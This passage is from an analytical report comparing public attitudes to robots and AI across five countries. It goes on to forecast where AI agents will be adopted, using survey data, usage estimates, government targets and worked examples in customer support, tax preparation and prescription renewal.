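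| United States (22) | 1.45 | 2.40 | 3.38 | 2.41 |
| Germany (68) | 2.25 | 3.25 | 2.49 | 2.66 |
| China (20) | 2.22 | 2.71 | 3.23 | 2.72 |
| Japan (54) | 2.04 | 3.17 | 3.09 | 2.77 |

The averages for Germany, China and Japan are within 0.11 points of each other, far too close to rank the countries with samples this small. Americans were the least negative overall, contrary to ITIF's suggestion. The Japanese were slightly more comfortable than the Germans with interacting with robots, but less comfortable with the emotional side. Most participants came from universities, so the results may not hold for whole populations.

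MacDorman and colleagues compared 479 academics at Indiana University with 237 at Osaka University. They used a questionnaire and an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort pictures and words with two keys. If someone sorts faster when robots share a key with weapons than when humans share a key with weapons, they associate robots more strongly with weapons. The test can pick up associations that people would rather not admit. The table compares only men because 95% of the Japanese participants were men.

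| Measure | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Preference, from −3 (people) to +3 (robots) | −1.76 | −2.23 |
| Warmth towards robots, from −5 to +5 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Implicit link between robots and pleasant words (negative: stronger for people) | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Implicit link between robots and weapons (positive: stronger for robots) | 0.15 | 0.23 |

The Japanese academics reported slightly warmer feelings toward robots and had far more experience with them, but both groups clearly preferred people. In earlier interviews, Japanese robotics researchers often cited Shinto to explain why their country accepts robots, but none said they held such beliefs themselves.

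MacDorman and colleagues attribute Japan's robot use less to attitudes than to its many engineering graduates, government planning and large companies that retrained workers instead of dismissing them. In *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (2022), Diana, Kawahara and colleagues tested 669 Japanese and Dutch participants. The Japanese gave more positive answers in questionnaires, but implicit tests showed no difference between the groups.

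### An experiment with money at stake

The best evidence of a real difference between Japan and the United States comes from how people behave in experiments. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, had 600 people in Japan play games for money and compared them with 604 Americans from an earlier experiment. Each person played once, against either a human or an AI agent.

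In the first game, player one can stop at once, which gives both players 30 points, or let player two decide. Player two then either shares, giving both players 70 points, or takes 100 and leaves player one with nothing. The AI agent cooperated as often as human players had in the same role. The table shows how many people shared when they were player two.

| Player one | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
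| Human | 66% | 75% |
| AI agent | 56% | 34% |

American participants were less than half as likely to share with an AI agent as with a human. Japanese participants shared with the AI 10 percentage points less often than with a human, a difference that could be due to chance. The Americans trusted the AI about as much as a human, expecting it to cooperate about as often, but they felt freer to exploit it. On a scale from 0 to 6, people who had exploited the AI rated their guilt at 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States.

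In the second game, both players chose at the same time. Japanese participants cooperated with AI agents (42%) about as often as with humans (41%), while American participants cooperated less with AI agents (36%) than with humans (49%). The national difference was weaker in this game and not statistically significant among those who expected their partner to cooperate. Both groups were online volunteers, and the researchers collected the two sets of data at different times.

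Karpus and colleagues chose these games partly because driverless cars will face similar situations. On a narrow road, a human driver who knows that a robotaxi will give way can force it to stop. If people drive as they played in the games, this should happen less often in Tokyo than in San Francisco. Yet Waymo's driverless service began in the United States and has not yet started in Tokyo, so how people treat driverless cars on the road evidently did not determine where the service was first introduced.

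### Trust in AI and who answers the surveys

Surveys of trust in AI show much larger gaps between countries. Middle East AI News' *UAE extends global lead in AI adoption* reports that about 67% of people in the UAE trust AI, compared with 32% in the United States, and credits both figures to Edelman's 2025 survey. Edelman's *Insights for the Technology Sector* (2025) gives the same American figure and 72% for China.

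Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025) reports a further poll from October 2025, with about 1,000 people in each of five countries:

| Country | Trust AI | Embrace its growing use | Reject its growing use |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 87% | 54% | 10% |
| Germany | 39% | 16% | 42% |
| United States | 32% | 17% | 49% |

Trust in AI tends to be lower in rich countries. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that 39% of people in advanced economies trusted AI, compared with 57% in emerging ones. The polling company Ipsos likewise found in *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Only 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI, the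 lowest share of any country in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, where the average is 54%.

The data are weakest for China and the UAE, the two countries with the highest trust. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) used nationally representative samples and reached people in Germany and Japan by phone, but it did not cover China or the UAE. Ipsos (2026) included the UAE in a survey for Google, but outside the United States it relied on online panels and people recruited while browsing the web.

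Most residents of the UAE are foreign workers, and those who live in company housing and work long shifts are unlikely to fill in online questionnaires. In KPMG's *97 percent of UAE residents now use AI* (2025), 97% of respondents used AI for work, study or private purposes. Microsoft estimates from its own software data that 64% of working-age people use generative AI. The definitions differ, but the gap suggests that KPMG's sample contains too many keen users.

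This bias probably does not explain all of the UAE's 35-point lead over the United States. Edelman (2026) finds that people with high incomes in the UAE are 20 points more trusting of institutions than people with low incomes. If half of a sample had high incomes when the true share was a quarter, and the same gap applied to AI, the survey would overstate trust by 5 points. People outside the online panels could still differ from panel members by more than this income gap.

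Edelman's figure for China has also changed a lot, falling from 78% in late 2023 to 72% in the 2025 report, then rising to 87% in October 2025, although the latest poll's margin of error is about 3 points. Chinese respondents may hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. In the October poll, Edelman did not ask them whether they trusted government leaders to tell the truth about AI.

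### Attitudes compared with use

None of these Edelman results include a figure for trust in AI in Japan, but Edelman's index of trust in institutions covers all five countries. Edelman (2026) gives China and the UAE 80 points each, the United States 47, Germany 44 and Japan 38. The table ranks the countries by trust and by the use of two machines. The UAE's last place for factory robots is an assumption because no reliable count exists.

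| Country | Trust in institutions | Trust in AI | Factory robots per worker | Driverless taxis per resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1= | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| UAE | 1= | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| United States | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Germany | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4= |
| Japan | 5 | No figure | 2 | 4= |

A rank correlation is +1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one reverses the other. Across the five countries, trust in institutions has a rank correlation of about +0.8 with adoption of driverless taxis and −0.9 with adoption of factory robots. Five countries are too few for either number to be strong evidence, but general trust in institutions cannot explain both results. The countries cannot be ranked on care robots because only Japan has a proper count, though Japan is very probably first despite having the lowest trust of the five.

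Japan's low score may be partly an effect of the questionnaire. Edelman counts people as trusting if they choose one of the top four points on a nine-point scale, and Japanese respondents tend to choose the middle more often than Americans do. Correcting for this tendency would raise Japan's score.

Countries rank in the same order when people are asked about driverless cars. In a 2015 survey of city dwellers by the World Economic Forum and the Boston Consulting Group, about three quarters of people in China said they would ride in a fully self-driving car, compared with about 70% in the UAE, half in the United States, 44% in Germany and just over a third in Japan. This is the best support for the cultural explanation, since the three most willing countries are the three that have driverless taxis today. But they are also the three where suppliers were based or a single authority invited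 them in. The United States also has about eight times as many driverless taxis per resident as China, although Americans were less willing to ride.

In a 2025 survey by the American Automobile Association, only 13% of American drivers said they would trust a self-driving car to carry them. That is much lower than the 2015 figure, but the 2025 question was stricter, so the difference does not measure a decline in willingness. Even so, Waymo was giving hundreds of thousands of rides a week.

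A robotaxi company does not need most people to like its cars. The 100 cars that Waymo and its partners plan for Tokyo would give about 2,000 rides a day at the American rate of about 20 per car. If a third of Tokyo's 14 million residents were willing to ride, only about one in 2,300 of them would need to do so each day. Public attitudes could lower the ceiling of the S-curve, but they are unlikely to delay its start. Factory robots depend even less on public opinion, because managers buy them and customers never see them.

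### Does trust follow use?

Adoption may also change attitudes, as people come to trust machines that already work well around them. The clearest example is San Francisco, where support for robotaxis rose from 44% of voters in 2023 to 67% in 2025, according to polls by GrowSF, a local political group that supports them. Regulators had allowed Waymo to charge for rides throughout the city in August 2023, when supporters were still a minority. Between the two polls, Waymo opened its service to everyone, and Cruise, whose car had dragged a pedestrian, left the market. Both changes could have improved opinions.

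J.D. Power, a market research company, found in 2025 that 76% of Americans who had ridden in a robotaxi were confident in the technology, compared with 20% of those who had not. People who already trusted driverless cars were more likely to try one, so the 56-point gap overstates the effect of riding. The same problem affects Edelman's finding that trust in AI was 36 to 45 points higher among people AI had helped to understand complex ideas than among those who had noticed no effect.

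Familiarity does not always improve attitudes. Aibo fans who had played with the robot dog were less negative about robots, but owning one made no further difference. In MacDorman and colleagues' study, people who knew nothing about robots felt warmer towards them (1.53) than people who knew something (0.45), perhaps because they were thinking of robots from films. In Wuhan, opposition grew as robotaxis became numerous enough to worry taxi drivers.

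Chinese and Emirati respondents were already more willing to ride in driverless cars in the 2015 survey, when nobody could yet book a driverless taxi anywhere, so robotaxi use cannot have caused the difference. Their optimism may have come from two decades of rapid growth in which new technology mostly made life better. That experience would also have encouraged their governments to invite robotaxi companies in.

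## AI agents: current use by country and how to forecast it

The UAE combines high trust in AI with the highest estimated use of generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. In the second quarter of 2026, an estimated 73% of its working-age residents used such a product, more than twice the share in the United States or Germany. Much of that use is probably people asking chatbots questions. An AI agent, by contrast, uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks, such as looking up a customer's order and then issuing a refund. Nobody publishes a comparable count of agents for the five countries, so a forecast of where they will spread has to draw on chatbot figures and on how earlier machines spread.

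### How many people use generative AI

The widest comparison comes from Microsoft, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period.

| | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 | World rank, first quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% | 1 |
| United States | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% | 21 |
| Germany | 28.6% | 31.1% | 32.3% | 23 |
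| Japan | about 19% | 22.5% | 24.7% | 48 |
| World | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% | |

The figures up to March come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The second-quarter figures come from البيان's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026), except Japan's, which comes from 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

Microsoft estimates the share of working-age people who use AI from anonymised usage data from its own software. It adjusts the data for the market share of other operating systems and devices, for internet access and for population. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which covers 147 economies. In a simplified, invented example, 40% of the computers that Microsoft can observe in a country use AI tools, 60% of working-age people have a computer, and people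 who use AI only on their phones add another fifth. The estimate is then 0.40 × 0.60 × 1.2, or about 29%.

The adjustments matter most where the observed users differ from the rest of the population. Many UAE residents are builders, drivers or cleaners who own a phone but no computer, so Microsoft has little data on what they do. A usage rate of 73% would mean that a large share of these workers also use AI. This is possible because phones are everywhere and chatbots translate well, but the data can't confirm it. A 2026 World Bank report places the UAE among the top ten countries for ChatGPT adoption, according to Ata's *The UAE ranked among the world's top 10 for ChatGPT adoption*. Both measures show heavy use, but only Microsoft's shows the UAE nine points ahead of Singapore, the next country.

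According to The Decoder, Microsoft credits the UAE's early start, including its 2017 national AI strategy for nine priority sectors. Language may matter as much. Most of the UAE's foreign office workers do their jobs in English, the language in which early chatbots worked best. In Japan, AI use grew by about a third between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, which Microsoft links to AI's improved Japanese. On one standard test of knowledge, GPT-3.5 scored 70% in English and 50% in Japanese in 2023. By 2025, GPT-5 scored slightly higher in Japanese than in English on a harder version of the test. AI may have spread late in Japan because early chatbots worked less well in Japanese, just as hybrid corn spread late in districts that lacked suitable seed.

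### Why nobody knows China's figure

Microsoft has the least insight into China because most Chinese users reach AI through domestic apps such as Doubao and DeepSeek, often on phones that run no Microsoft software. China is not among the 25 leading countries in the first-quarter report. tbreak's *UAE beats the world on AI adoption*, a blog post about an earlier Microsoft report, puts AI adoption in China at about 20% after DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025, double the earlier level. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that relying only on Microsoft's data can bias the results.

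China's official internet survey points to much wider use, with 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5% of the whole population. If nearly all of them were of working age, they would make up more than half of the working-age population. The survey relies on self-reports, and some respondents may count using a search engine that shows an AI summary. China could rank second among the five countries or last, depending on where its share falls between 20% and just over 50%.

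### What developers and firms report

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a different measure, dividing a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. A score of 1 means average use per working-age person. In its September 2025 report, the United States scored about 3.6 and Germany and Japan about 1.8 each. These scores suggest that Americans use Claude about twice as much per person as Germans do, although the two countries are almost level in Microsoft's figures.

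Both can be right, because they measure different things. Microsoft counts everyone who used AI at least once in the period, which roughly measures how widely AI has spread. Anthropic measures the amount of use, so one programmer who works with Claude all day counts for more than many people who ask it an occasional question. Anthropic's index also covers only Claude, which is particularly popular with programmers, and it has no data for China because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude there.

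Bitkom's *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026) reports that 57% of German firms used AI in September 2026, almost three times the share two years earlier. Nine in ten firms thought they were only at the beginning. American firms seem to be far behind, as the US Census Bureau put the share using AI at about 18% at the end of 2025.

Most of that gap probably comes from differences between the surveys. Bitkom questions firms with at least 20 employees, whereas the Census Bureau includes firms with only a few. For Germany in 2025, Bitkom reported 36%, while the federal statistics office, which also includes firms with 10 to 19 employees, reported 26%. Since two surveys of the same country can differ this much, a small gap between countries is weak evidence of a real difference.

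### Chatbots and agents with authority to act

Whether a system is usefully called an agent depends on what it may do without a person's approval. A support chatbot that only explains the refund policy has no authority to act. One that prepares a refund for an employee to approve resembles Level 2 driving, in which a person watches every move. One that pays the refund itself, up to a limit, is closer to Level 4. Companies have begun to allow this. TradeArabia's *AI agents move towards taking action says study* (2026) describes a report, apparently linked to the security company Cequence, in which agents issue refunds, update records and move money.

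Microsoft's user figures count people, so they don't include an agent that works through invoices on a company's server overnight. A country could therefore have many chatbot users and few agents.

Surveys that ask about agents directly tend to place the country in the headline near the top:

- **Germany:** Almost every second employee already uses agents at work, which puts the country in the world's leading group, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *HP-Studie* (2026). The survey, by the computer maker HP, covers office workers, as ntv's *Deutschland gehört zu Spitzengruppe bei Einsatz von KI-Agenten* (2026) makes clear.
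- **UAE:** More than half of organisations have introduced agentic AI, according to Combs (2026), in *UAE among 'most ambitious' AI markets, new report highlights*. A separate comparison of eight countries also placed the UAE among the leaders, as Combs (2026) reported in *UAE among global leaders in AI agent adoption, analysis shows*.

These numbers can't be ranked, because one counts employees and the other counts organisations. Respondents also decide for themselves what counts as an agent. If half of German office workers really gave agents authority to act, it would be odd for 43% of German firms to use no AI at all, although large firms employ more people and use more AI.

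Larger international surveys have other gaps. BCG's *AI at Work* (2026) covers 11,749 office workers and managers, including Americans, Japanese and Germans, but it combines the UAE with Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar and does not list China. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) covers 20,000 workers in ten countries, all of whom already use AI, so it cannot show how many people don't use it.

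The best record of what agents do comes from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and propose changes to it. According to Microsoft, agents were involved in 83,000 proposed changes worldwide in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026. Microsoft's only figures by country are for growth in all code uploads, which was 129% over a year in Japan and 78% worldwide. Programmers wrote part of that code themselves, so the Japanese figure is at best weak evidence that agent use grew faster there.

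### Government targets

| | Target | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| China | Over 70% uptake of new smart devices and AI agents, then over 90% | 2027, 2030 |
| UAE | Half of federal government sectors, services and operations run on agents | 2028 |
| Germany | AI-based work produces 10% of economic output | 2030 |
| Japan | Half of the public uses AI, later 80% | None |
| United States | No number for use | |

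China's 70% target comes from the "AI Plus" plan, which the State Council, the country's central government, issued in August 2025. The plan covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The target groups devices with agents, and the plan doesn't define what uptake is a percentage of. If a phone with a built-in assistant counts, China could reach 70% through ordinary phone sales even if few firms let an agent act alone.

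The UAE announced its target in April 2026, with a two-year deadline. Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate, had already committed 13 billion dirhams (about 3.5 billion dollars) to a plan for an "AI-native" government by 2027. These promises are more credible than a target for private firms, because the government can order its own departments to comply. But the government also decides which services count as run by an agent, and it has an interest in counting generously.

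China met its earlier robot targets only under the old count of workers, which shows how much the result depends on definitions. A forecaster can treat a target as evidence that officials will remove obstacles and pay for early projects, but should not use the target number as the forecast.

### What carries over from machines

The adoption lag for AI agents can be very short because they don't have to be shipped across a border like robots or get a permit for public roads like robotaxis. OpenAI launched Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, in the United States on 23 January 2025. Four weeks later it extended the service to Japan and most other countries, but not yet to the European Union. OpenAI doesn't offer its products in mainland China. By comparison, Baidu took 17 months to bring driverless rides to Dubai.

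Payback time also changes its meaning. A firm that rents an agent has hardly any purchase price to recover, so it compares costs task by task:

saving per task = labour cost − fee − cost of checking − expected cost of errors

Any positive result is a reason for a firm to start using an agent, and a purchase subsidy matters much less than it does for a lifting machine. Stopping is just as easy, because a firm can cancel an agent within a month, whereas a factory keeps a robot for about 12 years. The intensity of use can therefore fall as quickly as it rises. For example, Klarna, a Swedish payments company, launched an AI assistant in 23 countries at once. In its first month, early in 2024, the assistant handled two thirds of customer chats, as much work as 700 employees could do. In 2025, the chief executive said that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began hiring people again.

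**German works councils** have more power over agents than over robots, because the law requires their consent to technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. An agent that passes requests to staff and logs their response times is such a system. If the council and the employer can't agree, a conciliation board decides, so the council can delay an agent for months but can't block it indefinitely. In 2024, the Hamburg labour court refused to stop employees from using ChatGPT, because they used private accounts that their employer couldn't see. That reason would not apply to an agent that the firm installs and whose activity it logs.

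**Data rules** also differ. European law restricts purely automated decisions that significantly affect a person, and limits where personal data may go. In *KI im Unternehmenseinsatz 2026*, Stief (2026) writes that German firms are preoccupied with knowledge management, control over their data and compliance, while American firms spend heavily on software development. Her article is an overview on a trade website, and she does not test whether the rules slow German firms down.

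**Access to models** affects the adoption of AI agents, much as distance from the manufacturer's factory affects the adoption of robots. Chinese firms rely on domestic models. German firms barely use Chinese AI, and American suppliers are extending their lead in Germany, according to Bitkom's *KI aus China?* (2026). A decision in Washington or at an American company could therefore affect German agents overnight, whereas a German factory keeps its robots even if their maker leaves the country.

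**Liability** stays with people and companies, because an agent can't own money or hold insurance. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave wrong information about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The EU's new product liability rules cover software but not purely financial losses, so they would help a patient injured by an agent but not a taxpayer whose return it got wrong.

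### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2018, when South Korea led the world in robot use adjusted for wages, ITIF projected that China would take the lead by 2026 if growth rates held. By ITIF's own figures, the forecast came true early, with China's ratio of actual to expected use reaching 8 in 2021.

The revision of China's robot density changes the result. The sums below scale ITIF's ratios up or down with each country's density and keep its old wage data:

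| Robots per 10,000 workers, 2024 | Ratio to expected use |
|---|---|
| South Korea, 1,220 | 5.8 |
| China, 193 (105 million workers) | 4.8 |
| China, 166 (122 million workers) | 4.1 |

So China was still behind in 2024. If its density keeps growing by 17% a year, it could roughly catch up in 2026, but newer wage data would probably lower its ratio, because Chinese pay has risen fast. The forecast was right about the direction but is more likely than not wrong about the date. Density figures for 2026 will not appear before 2027.

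Robotaxi companies did worse at meeting their deadlines. Each promise below had a deadline and specified either a place or a number. These are well-known cases, not a random sample.

| Promise | Made in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla: a million robotaxis in 2020 | 2019 | First paid rides in 2025, with an employee on board |
| General Motors: driverless taxis in large cities in 2019 | 2017 | First paid driverless rides in 2022 |
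| Mobileye and Sixt: Munich in 2022 | 2021 | Never opened |
| Baidu: 65 cities by 2025 | 2021 | 22 cities |
| Volkswagen and Argo AI: Hamburg in 2025 | 2021 | Selected riders in 2026, with a safety driver |
| Honda and Cruise: Tokyo in early 2026 | 2023 | Cancelled |
| Waymo: San Diego and Las Vegas in 2026 | 2025 | Both opened in 2026 |

Waymo's promise was the only one kept. It looked about a year ahead, and the company already ran the same service in other American cities. The other promises depended on technology that did not work yet or on a partner that later gave up. Waymo lacks approvals in London, which shows that a working product does not guarantee the promised date where several authorities must approve the service.

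These predicted dates were all too early. Predictions for agents may not be, because suppliers already sell agents and an improvement reaches every customer with the next update, while a robotaxi company has to build cars and map streets. For agents that need no permission, a forecaster who adds several years to every company's date would probably predict dates that are too late.

### Six questions for a forecast

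The record of earlier machines suggests working through six questions, in this order:

1. **What is the task, and how much may the agent do alone?** Drafting a reply and paying a refund are different tasks, with different obstacles.
2. **Who can stop or delay it?** List every regulator, profession, union, works council and insurer whose consent the firm needs.
3. **Who pays for the agent, and does the payer gain if it works?** German accident insurers paid for the HAL exoskeleton because they also bore the later costs of an injury.
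4. **Who is liable for a mistake, and how large is the typical loss?**
5. **What labour cost does it save?** Use the pay of the people who actually do the work, including those abroad.
6. **Who supplies it, and may they sell it in that country and language?**

The second and sixth answers mainly determine the lag. Earlier cases give a rough scale for the delays. A body that can only force a negotiation, like the East Coast dockworkers' union with semi-automated cranes, delays adoption by months. A chain of approvals can delay it by years, as driverless cars in Germany suggest. Where a law forbids automating the task, the forecast depends mostly on politics, and the savings matter only because they give someone a reason to lobby.

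The third, fourth and fifth answers mainly determine how intensively a country uses the agent. If two countries are similar in who can object, the one where the agent saves more should end up using it more.

### Software support

The first worked example is customer support for a software product, where the agent resets accounts, changes subscriptions, explains error messages and refunds small sums. The company pays for the agent, keeps the savings and is responsible for the agent's mistakes, which are usually cheap. If one request in a thousand led to a 100-dollar loss, errors would cost an average of 10 cents per request.

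The table assumes that an employee resolves five requests an hour and that an agent costs one dollar per resolved request, about what the American supplier Intercom charges. Hourly labour costs are rough estimates: 28 dollars in the United States, 22 in Germany, 11 in Japan, 8 in the UAE and 6 in China.

| | Who can delay it | Labour cost per request | Saving after the fee | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
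| United States | Hardly anyone; unions in a few call centres | $5.60 | $4.60 | Domestic |
| Germany | Works council, data protection authority | $4.40 | $3.40 | Mostly American |
| Japan | Hardly anyone | $2.20 | $1.20 | Mostly American |
| UAE | Regulators of banks and telecoms, in those industries | $1.60 | $0.60 | Mostly American |
| China | Internet regulator, which registers public AI services | $1.20 | $0.20 | Domestic |

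Agents for this task are already available in all five countries, so the lag hardly matters. The forecast is for the share of requests that agents will resolve without a person at the end of 2028. The United States should come first. Germany should be second, because a works council delays a firm by months while the saving lasts for years. China comes third despite the small saving in the table, because its domestic models cost far less than a dollar per request and its firms meet little organised resistance. Japan and the UAE follow, in either order.

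This puts the UAE near the bottom, although it leads the world in Microsoft's estimates. The two rankings measure different things. Residents who use a chatbot save themselves time, but an employer in Dubai who replaces a support worker saves only a modest wage. Still, a study of more than 5,000 residents found that 85% of workers use AI and that they worry it will take their jobs (Abigael, 2026, *AI used by 85 per cent of UAE workers*).

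The United States has perhaps a 60% chance of coming first, and the rest of the ranking is little better than a guess. The biggest source of doubt is offshoring. Many American companies already buy support from the Philippines or India, where an hour of work may cost a third as much or less, so the agent often saves them about as little as it would in Dubai. German and Japanese support is harder to move abroad because few people elsewhere speak the languages, which could raise both countries in the ranking.

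Suppliers of support software record how many requests their AI agents resolve. If they published this by country and the share in the UAE was higher than in the United States at the end of 2028, the emphasis on wages would be wrong, and government pressure or general enthusiasm for AI would deserve more weight. If AI agents still resolved far fewer requests at German firms with a works council than at similar firms without one, the assumption that councils only delay adoption would also be wrong.

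### Tax returns and prescriptions

In most countries, the law reserves some decisions for licensed people, so the second question matters most here. Two examples are preparing a tax return for a paying customer and renewing a prescription for a patient whose condition is stable. The percentages are rough judgements of the chance that, by the end of 2028, people can legally buy the service from an agent without a licensed person checking each case.

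| | Who may prepare returns for others | Chance | Who may renew prescriptions | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Almost anyone, in most states | Already possible | Doctors and some other clinicians; an agent in Utah | Already possible in Utah |
| UAE | Registered agents, for businesses | 30% | Licensed doctors | 35% |
| China | Accounting and bookkeeping firms | 40% | Doctors; rules ban automatic prescriptions | 10% |
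| Germany | Licensed tax advisers and a few other groups | 10% | Doctors | 5% |
| Japan | Licensed tax accountants, even for free work | 5% | Doctors | 5% |

In the United States, a federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the Internal Revenue Service could not require ordinary tax preparers to pass an exam. Millions of Americans already file with software and sign the return themselves. An agent that asks questions, fills in the forms and submits them needs no new law. Customers who pay a preparer 200 dollars or more for a return have a good reason to switch.

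German and Japanese law protects tax advisers far more. Taxpayers there may use software for their own returns, but it's unclear whether a program that recommends what to claim counts as an adviser. Germany's highest civil court allowed an online contract generator in 2021, partly because it assembled standard text from a customer's answers without examining the individual case. The ruling may not protect an agent that does examine the case, which would give the chambers of tax advisers a reason to sue.

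Demand for tax-filing agents also differs by country. The UAE has no personal income tax, so only businesses need to file returns. In Japan, employers settle the tax of most employees at the end of the year. China's tax authority fills in much of the return in its own app. An agent could therefore be legal in these countries and still have few customers among private taxpayers.

Utah has gone furthest in letting AI agents handle prescriptions. In January 2026, the state let the company Doctronic run an agent that renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and after that the agent decides alone and refers doubtful cases to a doctor. Patients pay about four dollars, so the service doesn't need approval from health insurers. The company took out malpractice insurance for the agent, which settled the question of liability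 in advance. Other states are becoming more restrictive. Illinois, for example, banned AI from providing therapy in 2025.

The UAE ranks second because the health authorities of Dubai and Abu Dhabi could each approve a trial alone, as their transport authorities did for robotaxis. Most doctors there are foreigners, with less political influence than German or Japanese medical associations. But a wrong prescription can kill, and a government that wants to attract patients from abroad must protect its reputation, so a doctor will probably remain formally responsible for some years. China has the technology and a shortage of rural doctors, but its 2022 rules on online medical care forbid software to replace doctors or generate prescriptions automatically. Its regulators also stopped new permits for the whole robotaxi industry after Baidu's failure in Wuhan.

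In Germany and Japan, letting an agent renew prescriptions alone would require a change in the law or a formal exemption, against the wishes of doctors, whom both governments consult on health policy. Both countries are more likely to have agents prepare renewals for doctors to sign. This saves less because doctors still spend time signing, but it can spread with only the usual approval for medical software. If either country lets an agent renew prescriptions alone before 2029, or if Utah's trial ends without another state copying it, the ordering gives too much weight to who can object and too little to how well the agent works.
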